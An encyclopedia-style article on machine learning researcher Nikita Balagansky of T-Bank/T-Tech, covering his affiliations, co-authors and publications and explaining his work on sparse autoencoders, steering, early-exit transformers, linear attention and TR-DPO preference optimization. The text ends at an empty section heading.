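# Nikita Balagansky: machine learning researcher at T-Bank AI Research

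## Affiliations, collaborators and publications

Nikita Balagansky is a machine learning researcher at T-Tech, the name the Russian T-Bank's corporate group now uses to publish its research. He works on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Since late 2024 he has worked mainly on interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model stand for. He usually uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few parts, each ideally with a meaning a person can name.

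Between 2020 and 2024 he worked mostly on making language models more efficient and on preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is preferred. He then turned to matching and tracing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features across a model's layers. In 2025 and 2026 he worked on training SAEs and testing their features.

### Affiliations

The headers of his papers are the best record of where he has worked. The earliest, *Weight Squeezing* (2020) by Chumachenko, Gavrilov and colleagues, lists him at VK Lab, attached to the Russian internet company VK, and at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), and gives his MIPT email address. Papers from 2024 and 2025 still list MIPT alongside his employer. The affiliation does not show whether he studied at MIPT, worked there or both, and no degree, thesis record or job title for him has been found.

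There is no documented date for his move from VK to the bank. Pavel Kalaidin, the last author of *Weight Squeezing*, already had a Tinkoff address when that paper came out. Balagansky's papers list his employer as Tinkoff in April 2024, T-Bank in October 2024 and T-Tech in 2025. These are successive names for one business. The bank dropped the name Tinkoff in 2024, and the English research page of T-Technology Group carries TBank's copyright notice.

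His latest documented role is as a T-Tech author on *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, which appeared on 10 June 2026. Another paper from that month, *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, lists T-Tech and the AI Foundation and Algorithm Lab as its four authors' affiliations. In May 2026, the *Nikita Balagansky* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, listed him as a member of T-Tech's organisation there. He had uploaded a sparse autoencoder to the site about a month before.

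The research group works on language processing, reinforcement learning (training by reward), recommender systems and computer vision. T-Technology Group lists its priorities in language processing as aligning large models, making them more efficient and improving how they learn from a few examples. T-Bank (2024) reported that the group had more than 20 papers at major conferences and workshops in three years and supervised a laboratory at MIPT. That link might explain Balagansky's double affiliation, but there is no evidence that he belongs to the laboratory.

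The same July 2024 announcement introduced Omut AI, a laboratory the group runs jointly with Central University in Moscow. Its stated purpose is to research ways to keep AI safe and under continuous control, and its programme also includes model architectures and systems that combine text, sound and vision. Daniil Gavrilov heads the laboratory. Balagansky's name does not appear in the announcement. In March 2025 the parent company set up a wider research and development centre, which T-Bank (2025) described as covering AI and engineering, from databases to information security.

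### Collaborators

Daniil Gavrilov has co-written papers with Balagansky since *Weight Squeezing*, when both were affiliated with VK Lab and MIPT. He is a co-author of all 16 Balagansky papers whose author lists were found in the papers themselves or in bibliographies.

Gavrilov is last in 13 of those 16 author lists. In machine learning, the last place usually goes to the senior researcher, so he has probably directed much of the work. The order was less consistent in the early years. He and Balagansky swapped places between versions of *PALBERT* (2022), with Gavrilov first on the workshop version and Balagansky first on the main conference version. On *Weight Squeezing*, Gavrilov and Artem Chumachenko contributed equally and decided their order with a match of the video game Fortnite.

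The other regular co-authors fall roughly into two groups. Alexey Gorbatovski and Boris Shaposhnikov, with four shared papers each, mostly appear on work about training language models. Daniil Laptev and Gleb Gerasimov, with three each, mostly appear on the SAE papers, as do Vadim Kurochkin and Nikita Koriagin. Yaroslav Aksenov belongs to both groups and has five papers with Balagansky, more than anyone except Gavrilov.

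### Publications

The *Nikita Balagansky* pages on dblp, the ACL Anthology and CSAuthors list most of his publications. *Weight Squeezing* and three papers from 2026 bring the total to 21 titles. Each year given is the year a paper first appeared, and "preprint" means a paper posted online for which the bibliographies give no conference. ACL and EMNLP are conferences on language processing, while NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML cover machine learning in general. A dash marks the five titles that CSAuthors lists without authors.

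| Year | Title | Venue | Place among authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Weight Squeezing | Preprint | 3 of 4 |
| 2022 | PALBERT: Teaching ALBERT to Ponder | NeurIPS 2022 | 1 of 2 |
| 2022 | Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation | Preprint | 2 of 4 |
| 2022 | Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models | Preprint | 2 of 3 |
| 2023 | Democratized Diffusion Language Model | Preprint | 1 of 2 |
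| 2023 | Ahead-of-Time P-Tuning | Preprint | 2 of 2 |
| 2024 | Linear Transformers with Learnable Kernel Functions are Better In-Context Models | ACL 2024 | 2 of 6 |
| 2024 | Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment | ICLR 2025 | 7 of 8 |
| 2024 | Mechanistic Permutability: Match Features Across Layers | ICLR 2025 | 1 of 3 |
| 2025 | Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models | ICML 2025 | 2 of 4 |
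| 2025 | You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity | Preprint | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 | Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation | EMNLP 2025 | 5 of 6 |
| 2025 | Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy | EMNLP 2025 | 1 of 7 |
| 2025 | Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation | Preprint | – |
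| 2025 | Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting | Preprint | – |
| 2025 | VARAN: Variational Inference for Self-Supervised Speech Models Fine-Tuning on Downstream Tasks | Preprint | – |
| 2025 | Small Vectors, Big Effects: A Mechanistic Study of RL-Induced Reasoning via Steering Vectors | Preprint | – |
| 2025 | Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion | Preprint | – |
| 2026 | Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation | Preprint | 4 of 7 |
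| 2026 | Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces | Preprint | 3 of 6 |
| 2026 | Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders | Preprint | 3 of 4 |

Both men's Hugging Face pages also list a March 2026 paper by number, without its title. There may be papers more recent than those from June 2026.

Work on training methods has continued alongside the SAE papers. In May 2026 Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation*, took up distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In the on-policy version the student writes its own answers, and at each step training pulls its probabilities for the next word or word fragment towards the teacher's. Weak students write poor openings, so early in training the teacher's guidance goes to text that is hardly worth continuing.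 The team's method lets the teacher help write the openings. It draws each next token $a$, after the text $x$ so far, from a blend of the two models:

$$\mu_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \pi_S(a \mid x)^{1-\beta}\,\pi_T(a \mid x)^{\beta}$$

Here $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's share. The method uses the largest $\beta$ that keeps the blend within a set distance of the student. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The permitted distance shrinks to zero over a warm-up period, after which the student generates text without the teacher.

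On mathematics benchmarks, a student model with 1.7 billion parameters (trained weights) averaged 33.2% with this method and 32.3% with ordinary on-policy distillation. A student with 0.6 billion parameters, tested on a somewhat different set of benchmarks, averaged 44.4% and 44.0%. For both students, this method had the highest average of the seven that the team compared, but it led the runners-up by only 0.4 and 0.2 points. Because these leads are small and the team reported the checkpoint with the highest mean score for each method, the ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

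### Transformers and the residual stream

Almost all of this work concerns the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called that token's hidden state. In the language model that Koriagin and colleagues studied, a hidden state has 896 numbers.

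Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a plain neural network) processes each token's hidden state separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update from it and adds the update to it. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(h_{\text{mid}})$$

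Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so information that an early layer writes can survive through many later layers unless some block cancels it. It is therefore reasonable to look for the same concept in several layers of one model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a meaning of its own, since most of them take part in representing many unrelated things. SAEs rest on the assumption that meaning lies in directions instead, that is, in particular combinations of all the numbers, and that only a few of the many possible directions matter for any one token. An SAE learns a large dictionary of such directions and describes each hidden state with a handful of them. Gerasimov and colleagues write its two steps as follows:

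$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes the hidden state $h$ and computes a much longer list $z$, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ allows no negative values and sets most entries to zero. The remaining entries measure how active their features are on that token. The decoder then builds an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the original hidden state by adding up the features' decoder directions, which are the columns of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, in proportion to the features' activity. If one feature has activity 3, another 1.5 and all the rest zero, the result is three times the first direction plus one and a half times the second, plus the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$.

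Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises activity in $z$, though some designs leave it out. Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the SAE recovers, where 1 is perfect.

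The sparsity level, or l0, is the average number of features active on a token. More active features improve the reconstruction but make the description harder to read. The original design controls sparsity through the penalty term. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a difficult token can use more features than an easy one. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activity threshold for each feature. Koriagin and colleagues used BatchTopK with 16,384 features and about 50 active per token, or 0.3% of the dictionary.

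Features don't come with names, so researchers work out what a feature stands for by collecting the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they share. They often ask another language model for a one-sentence description. One feature in the text-to-speech study, for example, responds to the word "British" in descriptions of a speaker's accent. A convincing description is weak evidence by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs still produced features with plausible descriptions when trained on transformers that had random weights and had learned nothing.

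The weights provide another kind of evidence. Researchers compare two features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The comparison requires no text, and it works within one SAE or between two whose hidden states have the same length.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's output by altering its hidden states while it runs. In its simplest form, a researcher picks a feature, multiplies its decoder direction by some strength and adds the result to the hidden state at one layer. Subtracting the direction weakens the concept. Steering is useful for controlling a model and for testing a feature's label. If adding a supposed "laughter" direction makes a speech model produce more laughter, the feature influences laughter rather than only occurring alongside it.

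Koriagin and colleagues steered by a longer route, through the SAE itself. They encoded the hidden state, changed the activity of the chosen features and decoded the result:

$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar{Z}, \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the steering strength (not the penalty weight above), $s$ marks which features to raise or lower, $\bar{Z}$ holds a typical activity scale for each feature, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The model then continues from $\hat{h}'$ instead of its own hidden state, so it loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which simple addition would keep. At the layer where the team steered, explained variance was 0.82, the lowest of the layers they measured.

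In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, listed in the ACL Anthology, Viacheslav Sinii, Balagansky and four colleagues trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning instead of deriving them from an SAE. They added one vector per layer without changing the model's original weights. On mathematical reasoning, this matched the accuracy of models they had fully fine-tuned. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the vectors had roughly 130,000 trained values, about 0.0016% of the model's parameter count.

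## 2020 to 2024: cheaper language models and preference optimization

### PALBERT and early exit

A standard transformer sends every input through all of its layers, even when a few would be enough. This wastes computation and can reduce accuracy, an effect researchers call overthinking. ALBERT, a language model that runs a single layer 12 times, does better on some tasks if it stops after 10 passes.

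To let ALBERT stop early, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *PALBERT*, adapted PonderNet, a method that Banino and colleagues had published in 2021. PonderNet adds a small network, the Lambda layer, which reads the hidden state after each pass and outputs $\lambda_i$, the probability of stopping at layer $i$ if the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping exactly at layer $i$ is then

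$$p(i \mid x) = \lambda_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} (1-\lambda_j)$$

During training, a correct answer at each layer counts in proportion to the probability that the model stops there. A penalty keeps these stopping probabilities close to a preset distribution, which determines roughly how early the model should stop.

During inference, PonderNet stops at random after each layer with probability $\lambda_i$. For the same sentence, it can therefore stop at layer 2 on one run and at layer 11 on the next. Even if $\lambda_1$ is only 0.1, one run in ten ends after the first layer.

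PALBERT replaces the random choice with a fixed rule called Q-exit (Q for "quantile"):

1. Run the next layer and compute $\lambda_i$ from the result.
2. Work out $p(i \mid x)$ and add it to the total from the earlier layers.
3. If the total exceeds a threshold $q$, stop and answer from this layer. Otherwise go back to step 1.

If the first three values of $\lambda$ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the cumulative probability of stopping is 0.10, then 0.37, then 0.62, so with $q = 0.5$ the model always stops at layer 3. Stopping at the average or the most probable layer would also remove the randomness, but finding either requires running every layer first. Balagansky and Gavrilov also enlarged the Lambda layer and gave it both the previous and current hidden states, so that its output could depend on how the state was changing.

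They tested PALBERT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. On CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, PonderNet scored 50.8. Q-exit alone raised this to 55.7, and the full set of changes raised it to 57.4, so most of the gain came from the exit rule. Across eight GLUE test sets, PALBERT averaged 80.6, against 77.2 for PonderNet and 79.3 for PABEE, a competing method that stops once several layers in a row agree. ALBERT with all 12 layers averaged 80.3.

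Early exit was less beneficial with RoBERTa, whose layers each have their own weights. The method averaged 82.1, above PABEE's 81.3 but below the full model's 83.2. Balagansky and Gavrilov had no theoretical explanation for why $q = 0.5$ worked best. The results also depended heavily on the preset distribution, so tuning the method took a lot of computation.

Q-exit is also used in looped language models, which run the same stack of layers several times per token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adopted it for their Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* and credited PALBERT. In *LoopQ* (2026), a compressed Ouro model with $q = 0.25$ ran 24.1% fewer loops and lost 1.32 percentage points of accuracy.

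Stopping early may save less computation in practice than such averages suggest. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained looped models with up to eight loops per token. In one with 370 million parameters, tokens stopped after 2.8 loops on average. But models often generate many texts at once, and each batch has to wait for its slowest token. With 32 texts in a batch, the computation used rose to 4.4 loops per token, and a model with no stopping mechanism did almost as well with the same amount. Wu and colleagues also note that Adaptive Computation Time, a method from 2016, already used a cumulative threshold. PALBERT's contribution was to apply one to PonderNet's probabilities.

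### Smaller projects

The 2020 paper, *Weight Squeezing*, compressed a large teacher model by learning a mapping from its weights to those of a smaller student. Chumachenko and colleagues reported better GLUE results than with other transfer methods, with faster training. Balagansky returned to teacher and student models in the 2026 distillation paper, which trains on the models' outputs instead.

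In *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (2022), Askhat Sitdikov, Balagansky, Gavrilov and Alexander Markov introduced CAIF, which uses a classifier to guide a language model's choice of words. It beat related methods at avoiding toxic text and controlling sentiment, but it was slower. Balagansky's later work on controlling text steers hidden states instead.

Mark Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) that a model still produces good text when its parameters are a weighted average of those of a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) averaged pairs of fine-tuned models in the same way, and the style of the text changed smoothly with the proportions of the two models.

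Gavrilov and Balagansky's *Ahead-of-Time P-Tuning* (2023) is a method for adapting a model to a new task by training few parameters. They compared it with full fine-tuning on GLUE and the harder SuperGLUE. The group also aimed to train few parameters in its 2025 work on steering vectors.

Diffusion language models generate text by refining a whole passage over many steps. *Diffusion Language Models Generation Can Be Halted Early* (Lo Cicero Vaina, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2023) describes a way to estimate when a passage is finished and stop refining it, which cut generation time by 10–40% without lowering quality. The preprint's earlier title was *Democratized Diffusion Language Model*. Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026) have since made this decision separately for each token in *Just on Time*.

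### A learnable kernel for linear attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that becomes expensive on long texts. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $i$ is an average of the values so far, weighted by how well each key matches the token's query:

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \text{sim}(q_i,k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \text{sim}(q_i,k_j)}, \qquad \text{sim}(q,k) = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

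Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. The model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work.

Linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids this by replacing the exponential with a product $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$. The function $\phi$, loosely called the kernel, transforms queries and keys separately, so the query can move outside the sums:

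$$y_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)\,v_j^\top}{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)}$$

Neither sum now involves the query, so the model can keep both as running totals and update them once per token. Computation therefore grows only in proportion to the text's length. The drawback is that the totals have a fixed size, however much text they summarize.

Aksenov, Balagansky and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers with Learnable Kernel Functions are Better In-Context Models*, set out to improve a linear transformer called Based, by Arora and colleagues. With $x = q^\top k$, Based uses the first three terms of the exponential's Taylor series:

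$$\text{sim}(q,k) = 1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} = \frac{(x+1)^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

The square cannot be negative, so the similarity never falls below 0.5, and no token can get zero weight. In a long text, these small weights add up. If one relevant token appears among 2,000 irrelevant ones, the irrelevant tokens have a combined similarity of at least 1,000. The relevant token then needs a similarity of at least 9,000 to get 90% of the attention, which requires $x$ to be at least about 133. With a plain exponential, irrelevant tokens at $x = -5$ would total about 13, and the relevant one would need only $x \approx 4.8$.

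Based's curve also has its minimum at $x = -1$ and rises below it, whereas an exponential keeps falling as $x$ falls. The model therefore has to make $x$ exactly $-1$ to ignore a token.

The new model, ReBased, learns the shape of the curve during training:

$$\phi(q) = (\gamma_Q\,\text{norm}(q) + \beta_Q)^2, \qquad \phi(k) = (\gamma_K\,\text{norm}(k) + \beta_K)^2$$

$\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained parameters, and "norm" rescales the numbers to a standard range. In one dimension and without the rescaling, the similarity is a product of two squares, and it is zero whenever the key $k = -\beta_K/\gamma_K$. If the model has learned $\gamma_K = 1$ and $\beta_K = -2$, the square for a token whose key is 2 is $(2-2)^2 = 0$, so that token has no weight in the average. A query can make the similarity zero in the same way.

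Aksenov and colleagues tested this on multi-query associative recall, in which a model sees a list of key–value pairs and must later supply the values for given keys. They trained four very small models of each kind to recall 32 pairs. Average accuracy was 0.58 for Based and 0.63 for ReBased in texts of 256 tokens, and 0.51 and 0.61 in texts of 2,048 tokens. Learning the scale and shift without the rescaling gave 0.60, so the learnable curve explains nearly all of the gain on long texts. ReBased had no advantage in the largest of the four models, where both designs reached 0.99.

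The gain was much smaller on ordinary text. The team trained models of about 150 million parameters on the Pile, a large text collection, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Tokens measured | Based | ReBased | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 12.99 | 12.90 | 11.98 |
| Tokens that repeat earlier text | 3.27 | 3.25 | 3.07 |
| Other tokens | 37.02 | 36.73 | 33.95 |

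ReBased closed about a tenth of the gap between Based and ordinary attention, and it still spread its attention widely. On a recall task, the overlap between the tokens it attended to and the correct ones was 0.173, compared with 0.157 for Based and 0.999 for ordinary attention.

Later designs have tackled the recall problem differently, by changing how the model writes to its memory. Under the "delta rule", the model looks up what its memory already holds for a key and writes only the correction. *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) credits this rule with better associative recall, and *KDA+* (2026) combines it with gates that let old content fade, while using a linear kernel with no learned parameters. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) still includes a general kernel $\phi$ in its comparison of current designs, but the specific curve in ReBased seems to have had less influence than PALBERT's exit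 rule.

### Preference optimization with a moving reference

In April 2024, two months after the kernel paper, the group posted *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, with Balagansky as the seventh of eight authors. It appeared at ICLR 2025, as did his first paper on sparse autoencoders, but dblp shows that the sparse autoencoder preprint came out six months after this one.

It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to predict human preferences and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. DPO trains directly on pairs of answers by minimizing this loss:

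$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

For a prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of it from before preference training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the reference does, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference.

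As a model trained with DPO moves away from the reference model, its answers first improve and then get worse, a problem called overoptimization. One likely cause is that the loss depends only on the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If both start at 10% and training lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%, the loss improves, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, which may be bad. In practice, the probabilities of both answers usually fall.

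Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, suggested that the model gets stuck in this decline because the loss surface flattens as the gap widens. Moving the reference up to the current model resets the gap to zero and restores the curvature. They tried two ways of doing so. The soft update blends the two models' weights at every training step:

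$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\pi_\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

The hard update copies the whole model into the reference once every $\tau$ steps:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \pi_\theta$$

The team cited the 2022 interpolation paper as a reason to expect blended weights to work. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the original reference makes up only about 1% of the blend after five steps, so it soon stops tying the model to its starting point. The team called the result TR-DPO, for "trust region", after optimization methods that search only within a limited range at each step. They made the same change to two relatives of DPO, IPO and KTO, to produce TR-IPO and TR-KTO. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the answers instead of an ever larger one, and KTO weighs losses more heavily than equal gains.

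The first tests used Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Against the matching method with a fixed reference, the hard update won more often than it lost in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the soft update in 10 of 18. The team then trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a strong baseline. These are the win rates in per cent, corrected for answer length:

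| Starting model | Method | Fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base | KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruct | KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The fixed-reference scores come from an earlier study by Meng and colleagues, whose set-up the team copied, so the models being compared were not trained together. The results also depend heavily on the speed of the updates. The Llama runs used $\alpha = 0.8$, but with that setting the smallest Pythia model lost to plain DPO in 75.4% of comparisons on the Reddit task and won 19.0%.

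To test the overoptimization explanation more directly, the team trained Pythia models with different values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 score their answers to provocative prompts. Models trained with a moving reference scored higher than fixed-reference models at the same distance from the starting model, when that distance was large. Lowering $\beta$ with a fixed reference did not produce the same improvement.

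Outside evidence supports the gain over DPO but gives no clear verdict on whether to keep a reference at all. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, compared TR-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, a method from Meng and colleagues that has no reference model. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates were:

| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO |
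|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 |

Yuan and colleagues' own method, HyPO, beat all three by ignoring the reference model only on pairs where that model favours the rejected answer. But HyPO also used a stronger reference model. Without it, HyPO scored 29.3 and 45.3 on the two Llama models, below TR-DPO.

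Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Pre-DPO* that frequently updating the reference model weakens the restraint on the model being trained and makes DPO treat all training pairs more alike. Instead, they trained a model once, used the result as a fixed reference and started again from the original model, which raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 points on average. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that if noisy preferences have already distorted a model, using it as the next reference carries the error forward. This is a serious concern with unreliable data, for which *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) found that DPO needs very strong restraint. The benefit of a moving reference can also be small. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), a slowly moving one added only 0.4 points on both mathematics and question answering.

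Gorbatovski and colleagues also reported gains for TR-DPO on Arena-Hard, another test with GPT-4 as the judge, but those gains could depend on which model is the judge. When *LSC-DPO* (2026) used the newer GPT-4.1 to re-score the Llama 3 base models that Meng and colleagues had released, every preference-trained model scored below the model it had started from. TR-DPO was not among the models re-scored.

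TRL, a software library for training language models, now includes TR-DPO, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a remedy for outdated reference models. Training methods still differ in whether and when they update the reference. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the methods for Kimi K1.5 and K2 use the current model as the reference, OAPL and KARL replace the reference periodically, and the original versions of A\*-PO and SPO keep it fixed.

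## 2024 to 2025: matching and tracing features across layers

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer of a model. The features in each SAE are in arbitrary order, so feature 500 at layer 10 generally has nothing in common with feature 500 at layer 11. Its match at layer 11 may be feature 9,204. With around 16,000 features per layer, nobody can find these matches by reading descriptions. In two papers, Balagansky and his co-authors looked for them automatically by comparing the SAEs' weights.

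### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which pairs the features of two layers without running any text through the model. It assumes that a concept keeps roughly the same decoder direction from one layer to the next. If $d_i^A$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ at layer $A$, the method looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance:

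$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B \rVert^2$$

Here $F$ is the number of features in each SAE, and $\pi(i)$ is the partner of feature $i$ at layer $B$. This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each of $F$ workers one of $F$ jobs at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms can solve it. Ainsworth and colleagues had used the same idea in 2022 to align two neural networks whose neurons were in different orders. SAE Match compares both encoder and decoder weights, but decoder weights alone worked about as well, while encoder weights alone worked poorly.

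The main experiments used JumpReLU SAEs, with a threshold $\theta_i$ for feature $i$. Hidden states grow longer in later layers and the thresholds rise with them, while the decoder directions stay about the same length. The team therefore "folded" the thresholds into the weights before matching. For each feature, with decoder direction $d_i$ and encoder weights $e_i$:

$$d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad e_i' = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

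The encoder's constant for that feature shrinks by the same factor. The SAE's output does not change, because the feature's activity falls exactly as much as its decoder direction grows.

Folding can change which features look alike. Suppose two features have identical decoder vectors of length 1 but thresholds of 2 and 10. Before folding, the squared distance between the vectors is 0. After folding, the vectors have lengths 2 and 10, so the squared distance is $(10-2)^2 = 64$.

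However, only differences between thresholds within a layer can change the best pairing of decoder directions. If every threshold in the layer were five times higher, all the possible pairings would be affected alike and the best one would stay the same. Balagansky and colleagues found that folding led to more pairs with similar descriptions. But when the group compared variants again in 2025, folding had almost no effect on the pairing in most of them. It was mainly useful for converting activity levels from one layer's scale to the next layer's.

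SAE Match can link distant layers by chaining its pairings. If feature 12 at layer 10 pairs with feature 70 at layer 11, and feature 70 pairs with feature 5 at layer 12, the chain links feature 12 to feature 5. A mistake in any pairing carries over to all later layers.

### Tests on Gemma 2

The team tested SAE Match on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, using SAEs that Google had released. GPT-4o had already written descriptions of the SAEs' features for the website Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini compared the descriptions of paired features and labelled each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". Each experiment used about 1,600 judgments, covering 100 feature paths across 16 layers. Pairs with closer weights were more likely to have similar descriptions.

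Almost no pairs in the early layers were labelled "same", and the share began to rise only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attributed this mainly to uneven sparsity. The SAEs at layers 2 to 5 averaged 141, 59, 125 and 68 active features per token. When the team chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched features reconstructed the next layer's hidden states better.

Uneven sparsity is probably not the whole explanation. The levels in layers 5 to 10 ranged only from 68 to 77, about as even as in the later layers where matching worked. The team also suggested that each early feature may have several unrelated meanings, which a short description captures badly. Consistent with this, paired features in the early layers were still sometimes active together.

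The team then followed features forward from layers 10, 12 and 20. The similarity of the descriptions declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. Chained pairings worked for nearby layers but diverged from direct matching for more distant ones.

In another test, the team used matched features to skip a layer. They encoded the hidden state at one layer, renumbered the active features according to the pairing, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. The model then continued from the decoded state. From layer 10 onwards, this worsened the model's predictions only slightly on web text, Wikipedia articles and code, except at the last layer, where predictions on code worsened more.

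This is weaker evidence for the pairings than it seems, because a simpler substitute did at least as well. The team also reconstructed the hidden state with the earlier layer's own SAE and passed the result on without matching features. Matched features explained less variance than this reconstruction in the early layers and did as well only in later ones. In a separate test on layers 20 and 21, they also harmed the model's predictions more. The small effect of skipping a layer may therefore mostly reflect how little a single late layer changes the hidden state.

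The paper's formula for explained variance, $\text{Var}(\hat{x}-x)/\text{Var}(x)$, gives the unexplained share. Explained variance is 1 minus that value. The authors treat higher results as better, so the error is probably in the formula and not in the measurements.

A more basic limit is that one-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner, even if the feature's concept first appears at that layer, and cannot show two features merging into one. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledged that some features do not match in this way. The automatic descriptions are another weak point, since two features can have similar descriptions but respond to different text.

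### Flow graphs

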